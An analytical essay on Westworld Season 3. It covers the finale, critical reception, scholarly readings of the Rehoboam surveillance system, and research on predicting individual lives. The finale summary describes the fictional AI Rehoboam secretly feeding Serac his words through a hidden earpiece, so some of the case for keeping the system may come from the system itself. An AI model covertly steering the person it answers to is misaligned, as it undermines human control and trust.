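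The finale, "Crisis Theory", which HBO broadcast on 3 May, mostly vindicates Dolores. Serac captures Caleb before he can use the drive and has him ask Rehoboam what Solomon's strategy would do. It would lead to population collapse and the end of human civilisation, according to TVLine's *Westworld Season 3 Finale Recap* (2020). Maeve then realises that Serac has been repeating words Rehoboam feeds him through a hidden earpiece. He admits that he chose to obey it, and she turns against him. Serac has connected Dolores's mind to Rehoboam to search it, but she has meanwhile passed control of the machine to Caleb, who has it erase itself. Bernard admits that he misjudged her. The outcome is much bleaker in Season 4, which begins seven years later and then jumps ahead another 23, by which time Charlotte's double controls most of humanity. The people she can't control are once again called outliers,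 as Bobic (2022) explains in *Outliers Are the Key to the Survival of the Human Race*. Caleb has died, and TV Insider's *What Just Happened to [Spoiler] on ‘Westworld’?* recounts how the double has remade him hundreds of times as a host.

Even in the finale, Caleb's freedom is open to question. Maeve tells him that Dolores picked him for his capacity to choose, but The A.V. Club's *Westworld offers a shallow hope for the future* pointed out that his big choice is to do what Dolores told him. A flashback in the same episode is better evidence that he can choose for himself. Years earlier, after an army exercise in a Delos park, other soldiers wanted to rape the hosts, including Dolores, and Caleb talked them out of it when he had no plan to follow and nothing to gain.

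### How reviewers took it

On Rotten Tomatoes, 53 per cent of 19 reviews were favourable, fewer than for "Genre", and the average score was 6.46 out of 10. About 813,000 people watched the episode's first broadcast.

The A.V. Club's reviewer thought the story was sound but told flatly. He liked the idea that people are just another kind of host to Serac, and found none of the revelations absurd. But he thought Caleb had been so blank until then that a secret past hardly changed him, and he compared the episode to a Wikipedia summary, with a plot to admire but little to feel. The trip to Solomon reminded him of a video game errand, in which Dolores might as well have come for a password. That is unfair to Solomon's account of the outliers, which the season badly needed, but Solomon does mostly explain things while Caleb stands and listens.

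Doux Reviews saw the twist coming, having guessed from the start that Caleb's memories were unreliable, but still gave the episode four out of five. Telltale TV thought the flashbacks went on long after viewers had understood them, whereas Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 7 Review* liked how each one added a little more, and also gave the episode four out of five. Winter Is Coming gave it an A and welcomed the return of complicated plotting. Several reviewers praised Aaron Paul, who plays Caleb. SlashFilm called the whole season a wasted opportunity.

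In *Westworld Season 3 is just a lazier version of Isaac Asimov's Foundation*, for Inverse, Britt objected to the science. In Asimov's novels, the mathematician Hari Seldon invents psychohistory, which forecasts the fate of a galactic empire. It needs a population of many billions, works over several generations, and fails if people know about it. It doesn't try to forecast individuals. Serac has one planet and less than 30 years of work behind him, and he wants to manage everybody. Britt adds that Serac is also bad at keeping secrets, since Whitman explains the whole scheme to his kidnappers and Rehoboam sits in the lobby of a public building.

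Britt is right that crowds are easier to forecast than individuals. Suppose each of a million people has a 30 per cent chance of moving house this year and decides independently. The number who move will almost certainly be within about 1,400 of 300,000, because individual surprises largely cancel out. The forecast for any one person remains 30 per cent, however large the population. Serac can partly overcome this limit by restricting people's options, which Seldon doesn't attempt on nearly the same scale.

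But the surprises cancel out only if people act more or less independently, and a leader can move millions in the same direction. Asimov saw this problem too. In *Foundation and Empire*, a mutant called the Mule, who can control other people's emotions, conquers much of the galaxy and ruins the forecasts of Seldon, who had not allowed for anyone like him.

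## How critics and scholars read the system of control

Most reviewers judged the season episode by episode. A few critics and academics looked at the whole season and asked what kind of power Serac holds, who benefits from it, and whether the season offers any useful insight into it.

### A violation of human rights

In *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium*, published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Zarmsky (2021) asks which human rights Incite would violate if it existed today. She treats the park as a metaphor for social media companies. She also notices that Caleb's phone shows Incite as his mobile carrier, which would explain how the company gets some of its data. She adds that real American carriers have sold their customers' location data.

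Zarmsky's main argument concerns privacy. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both forbid arbitrary interference with it. A company's use of personal data is arbitrary unless the person has given informed consent or the law provides another legitimate basis. Zarmsky finds neither in the season. Nobody discusses consent, and the violence after the leak suggests to her that people did not know Incite was using their data. She doubts that a human rights court would accept Serac's likely defense, that he was saving humanity, because the aim is so vague.

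Zarmsky places the leak at the end of the season, but it happens in "Genre", the episode she quotes at the start of her essay. The mistake hardly affects her legal argument, because secret data collection violates people's privacy no matter when they find out, but it does affect what she can infer from the riots. Later episodes reveal that Dolores arranged some of the violence, and people might have rioted over their forecasts even if they had known about the data for years. Caleb is better evidence, since he believes the official story about meritocracy until Dolores shows him his file.

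Zarmsky also calls the system discriminatory. She argues that algorithms judge people by the characteristics of groups they belong to, treat correlation as causation, and ignore what a person might choose to do. Caleb's file supports her only in part. Rehoboam's data includes many details about Caleb himself, even what he said in a diner when he was eight. But the system also counts his mother's schizophrenia against him, which can only show how often people with such a parent get into difficulty, not whether Caleb will.

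Zarmsky's argument about the "free development" of personality, a phrase from Article 22 of the Declaration, is stronger because it doesn't depend on how Incite got its data. Even if Caleb had signed a consent form, Incite would have kept him from trying other work and finding out what he was good at. She adds that people who can't be anonymous are less likely to speak freely.

She says much less about imprisonment, mentioning only that the system may have high-risk people locked up. The frozen outliers have had no trial and have no release date. The language of privacy law seems to understate what Serac has done to them.

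The Covenant allows states to suspend some rights, including privacy, when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. The government must officially proclaim the emergency and do no more than the situation strictly requires. Serac could argue that Paris was such an emergency, but his programme is secret and has no end date, so it would fail this test even if he were right about the danger.

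Zarmsky sees enforcement as a bigger problem. She points out that Incite's executives never discuss the human rights checks that businesses should carry out under United Nations principles. Those principles aren't binding, though, and a government that Serac can threaten with removal is unlikely to prosecute him. Zarmsky accepts that human rights law works only if states and companies respect it, and that national courts and independent oversight are also needed.

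### A machine against revolution

Barría-Rodríguez takes Serac's aim much more seriously. He calls Serac a model conservative and Rehoboam the ultimate machine of counter-revolution, and he supports this reading with a survey of conservative political thought.

Barría-Rodríguez begins with the 17th-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that if everyone followed their own opinion of good and evil, disagreement would turn into hatred and then war, so people should obey a ruler strong enough to protect them. Barría-Rodríguez sees Rehoboam as that ruler on a global scale. From Edmund Burke, an 18th-century critic of the French Revolution, he takes the idea that people who can't restrain their own appetites need someone else to restrain them. Joseph de Maistre, a royalist writing at about the same time, held that a counter-revolution should be the opposite of a revolution, not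 a revolution in the other direction. This idea fits Serac, who prefers to remove people who might start an uprising before it begins.

Barría-Rodríguez also compares Rico, which pays outliers to catch other outliers, with the American founders' plan for a government in which rival interests keep one another in check. His most recent comparison is with Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, who said in 1986 that the country would not have progressed if his government had kept out of very personal matters, such as who people's neighbours were and how they spat. But Lee said this openly, and Singaporeans knew who was interfering in their lives.

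Barría-Rodríguez then asks whether readers in Serac's position would act against the outliers or let them cause the collapse that the AI predicts. He points out that democracies also use police, armies and intelligence services against people who threaten public order. He asks why Dolores's idea of freedom should win, given where Rehoboam projects it will lead, and whether the system's failures have a right to destroy it for everyone else.

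According to TV Obsessive, Serac says in the finale that Solomon's strategy would wipe out human civilisation within 125 years. If that projection is true, it is hard to insist that Caleb's career matters more than civilisation's survival.

But this is another projection that no outsider can check, and the size of the threat makes the argument too easy to win. If ten billion lives are at stake and the forecast has only a one in 1,000 chance of being right, the expected loss is still ten million lives, so a ruler could justify terrible cruelty with a forecast that is almost certainly wrong. Rehoboam has also been feeding Serac his words through an earpiece, so some of the case for keeping the system may have come from the system itself.

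Barría-Rodríguez thinks the finale confirms that humanity will collapse without paternalism, but it ends with fires and exploding buildings moments after Caleb's decision, much too soon to tell. He also writes that Rehoboam contains troublesome people and doesn't exterminate them, despite Serac's remark about using war as a "wood-chipper". His question about the rights of the system's failures assumes that half of humanity received no bad news, a claim he doesn't support.

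The main difficulty with Barría-Rodríguez's reading is that conservatives tend to distrust planners. He knows this and quotes Roger Scruton, a British conservative philosopher who thought a society could not advance towards its goals under one plan and one leader, because knowledge is spread among many people and no one at the top has enough of it. Barría-Rodríguez answers that Rehoboam works in the shadows and so never quite becomes a central authority. This is unconvincing, because a plan can be central even if its author hides it.

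Burke might well have counted the Seracs among the revolutionaries, because he defended customs that had developed over generations and they designed Rehoboam within Caleb's lifetime. De Maistre believed that God directs history, but the Seracs decided there was no god and built Rehoboam to serve as one. Hobbes is the best match, though even he thought people could resist anyone who came to kill or imprison them, so he would have allowed the outliers to fight back.

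### A revolt against capitalism

Barría-Rodríguez treats Serac's threat to the president of Brazil as part of keeping the world in balance. Faucheux's *Review of WESTWORLD, Seasons 2-3* (2021), published in the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association, cites the same scene as a sign that democracy has become a joke. Faucheux sees Dolores as a revolutionary hero who might free people from the system Liam Dempsey represents, "decadent, unfettered, nepotistic capitalism at its worst".

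Faucheux draws her evidence from both seasons. Delos carries on after the massacres in its parks, and a surviving board member mentions only the effect on its shares. Murderers go unpunished, and rich people can hire the police as mercenaries. Caleb's friendships depend on criminal gig work, and violence, addiction or corruption has damaged the families of all the main human characters. She also argues that meritocracy gives everybody outside the park the same illusion of freedom that the Wild West gives guests. In her view, the technology controls the population through eugenics to get as much labour as possible out of it.

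She is right about the eugenics, since the system doesn't approve Caleb for children and the frozen outliers can't have any. The point about labour is weaker, because Serac is already the richest man in the world and he freezes people who could be working for him. Liam inherited his place at Incite, which fits nepotism, but Serac holds the real power.

Faucheux calls Serac's plot "cartoonish at best", partly because the show never explains the destruction of Paris, and she has trouble believing in him as a person. Her economic reading works better if it is about how Serac built the system, which he could hardly have done without capitalism, even if he didn't build it to make money. A billionaire paid for Rehoboam after Serac and his brother predicted the stock market, and people hired through a gig-work app round up its victims.

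Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism suggests a closer link between profit and control. Her 2019 book describes how companies such as Google and Facebook collect people's online data to predict what they will do. Other businesses use the predictions to reach people when they are most likely to buy. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) explains that the technology companies earn more when their predictions are more accurate. They also control what their users see, so they can shape behaviour as well as predict it. *Personal autonomy and surveillance capitalism* (2023) concludes that such companies will try to reduce people's autonomy because it is profitable.

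Neither work discusses *Westworld*, but by the same reasoning a company like Incite would have a commercial motive for reconditioning, since more predictable people would make its forecasts more valuable. Zuboff's theory helps explain why a company would build something like Rehoboam, but it is less helpful in explaining why Serac uses it as he does. An advertiser doesn't much care what becomes of a customer after the sale, whereas Serac cares what people do with their whole lives. The season also shows little about who pays Incite for its forecasts.

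### Does the season work as social criticism?

Abigail Nussbaum of Wrong Questions doubts that the show's writers thought their premise through. She asks why a world run by a single AI to protect humanity from itself still has wars, rampant inequality and people without healthcare. She suggests that an unequal society may be easier to control, and that societies have always dealt with potentially violent young men by sending them to fight, but she complains that the season doesn't use these ideas.

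That criticism is a little unfair about war, because Serac's "wood-chipper" line is close to her own suggestion. The season also partly addresses poverty. In a speech that Barría-Rodríguez reproduces, Solomon says crime, hunger and want fell around the world once the outlier programme began. But Solomon is the only source for this claim, and Caleb still has to commit crimes to help pay for his mother's care.

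Nussbaum is more persuasive about surveillance. In the first episode, Dolores gets into a shootout and a car chase across a major city, and no police turn up, although Rehoboam supposedly monitors everybody. Later, Serac realises that Charlotte is a host because she contacted her family during a crisis, which, according to Rehoboam, the real Charlotte would never have done. But an earlier flashback shows the real Charlotte crawling away from gunfire and stopping to record a message for her son.

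Rehoboam reaches the right conclusion about Charlotte for a false reason. Nussbaum can't tell whether this is a plot hole or a hint that the system's analysis is worthless. If the writers intended the error, it is some of the season's best evidence against Serac's confidence. They never follow it up, which makes a plot hole more likely.

Nussbaum also finds the final choice facile. Caleb has to choose between safety under Rehoboam and a freedom that Serac says will destroy humanity within a few generations. She compares this to the ending of the 2000 computer game *Deus Ex*, and prefers the game because its hero has been through enough to make the decision matter. She thinks Caleb does what the plot needs him to do, in a world so unconvincing that safety and freedom feel "equally meaningless".

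Dolores gives a reason for choosing freedom. Flicks' *Westworld episode 8 season 3 recap* quotes her telling Caleb that the people who built both their worlds assumed humans had no free will. She once agreed, but now thinks free will exists and is very hard. If she is right, Serac was wrong about what people are capable of, and his projections may be wrong too. But one decent soldier in a flashback doesn't prove much about humanity, and the finale gives Caleb very little time to think about how his decision could harm other people. The show could have drawn on the aftermath of the leak to give him a harder choice.

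Primetimer's *Westworld hasn't been able to fix its villain problem* quotes David Sims of The Atlantic, who argued that each season finds a new villain in society. The first blamed human nature, the second blamed the company that was spying on its guests, and the third blamed big data. Sims considered big data a worthy and timely subject, which Alex Garland's series *Devs* had also taken up that year, but concluded that it "simply doesn't make for a compelling onscreen villain".

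At least two scenes in the season count against Sims. Caleb reading his own words in the diner and the psychiatrist opening her profile are both gripping because we see how the data affect someone. Sims has a better case about the plot. Dolores needs somebody to fight, and a computer in a lobby can't fight back, so Serac has to. The plot therefore depends heavily on a character whom Faucheux, who otherwise admires the season, couldn't believe in.

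### Could a real system predict people's lives?

Zarmsky calls the season's future "not an entirely crazy prediction", and Barría-Rodríguez says that we already face the issues Rehoboam raises. Researchers have tested how well anyone can forecast individual lives, and the forecasts were poor. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes by age 15 for American children and their families, using 12,942 survey variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The best forecast of school grades scored 0.19, where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why.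 The researchers divide the expected error into the variation among people whose records are identical and the model's error in estimating the average for those people. A better algorithm can reduce only the model's error. One boy did badly in the term when he took his online classes in the basement, where he played video games. One girl's father died after the period the data covered. Rehoboam might have detected the video games, but it couldn't have found the father's death in records from years earlier.

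Better records do help predict individual lives. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used daily records of health, work, income and addresses for about six million people in Denmark. Its model, life2vec, predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. It scored 0.41, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and beat the other methods by 11 per cent. But in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), a version of life2vec did no better than simpler methods. For that study, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The best model using government records identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and only 55 per cent of the people it picked had one. Predictions based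 on a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people did at least as well, largely because the survey asked whether they wanted children. Chance in conception and pregnancy would cause some errors even if researchers knew everyone's intentions.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far, with the most discouraging results. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they returned to the American families and trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes. The median score was 0.03 on the scale used for the school grades, although household income reached 0.53. They used standard methods and data on about 2,100 families, so a company with Incite's records might do better. *LifeSentence* (2026) also found that a language model trained on about 65,000 people's lives beat traditional models across 18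 tasks. Still, none of these results comes close to the suicide forecast in Caleb's file. But Incite could do much of its damage without that accuracy, because employers can reject Caleb over a bad forecast as easily as a good one. Less accurate forecasts would also strengthen Zarmsky's complaint that the system is arbitrary.
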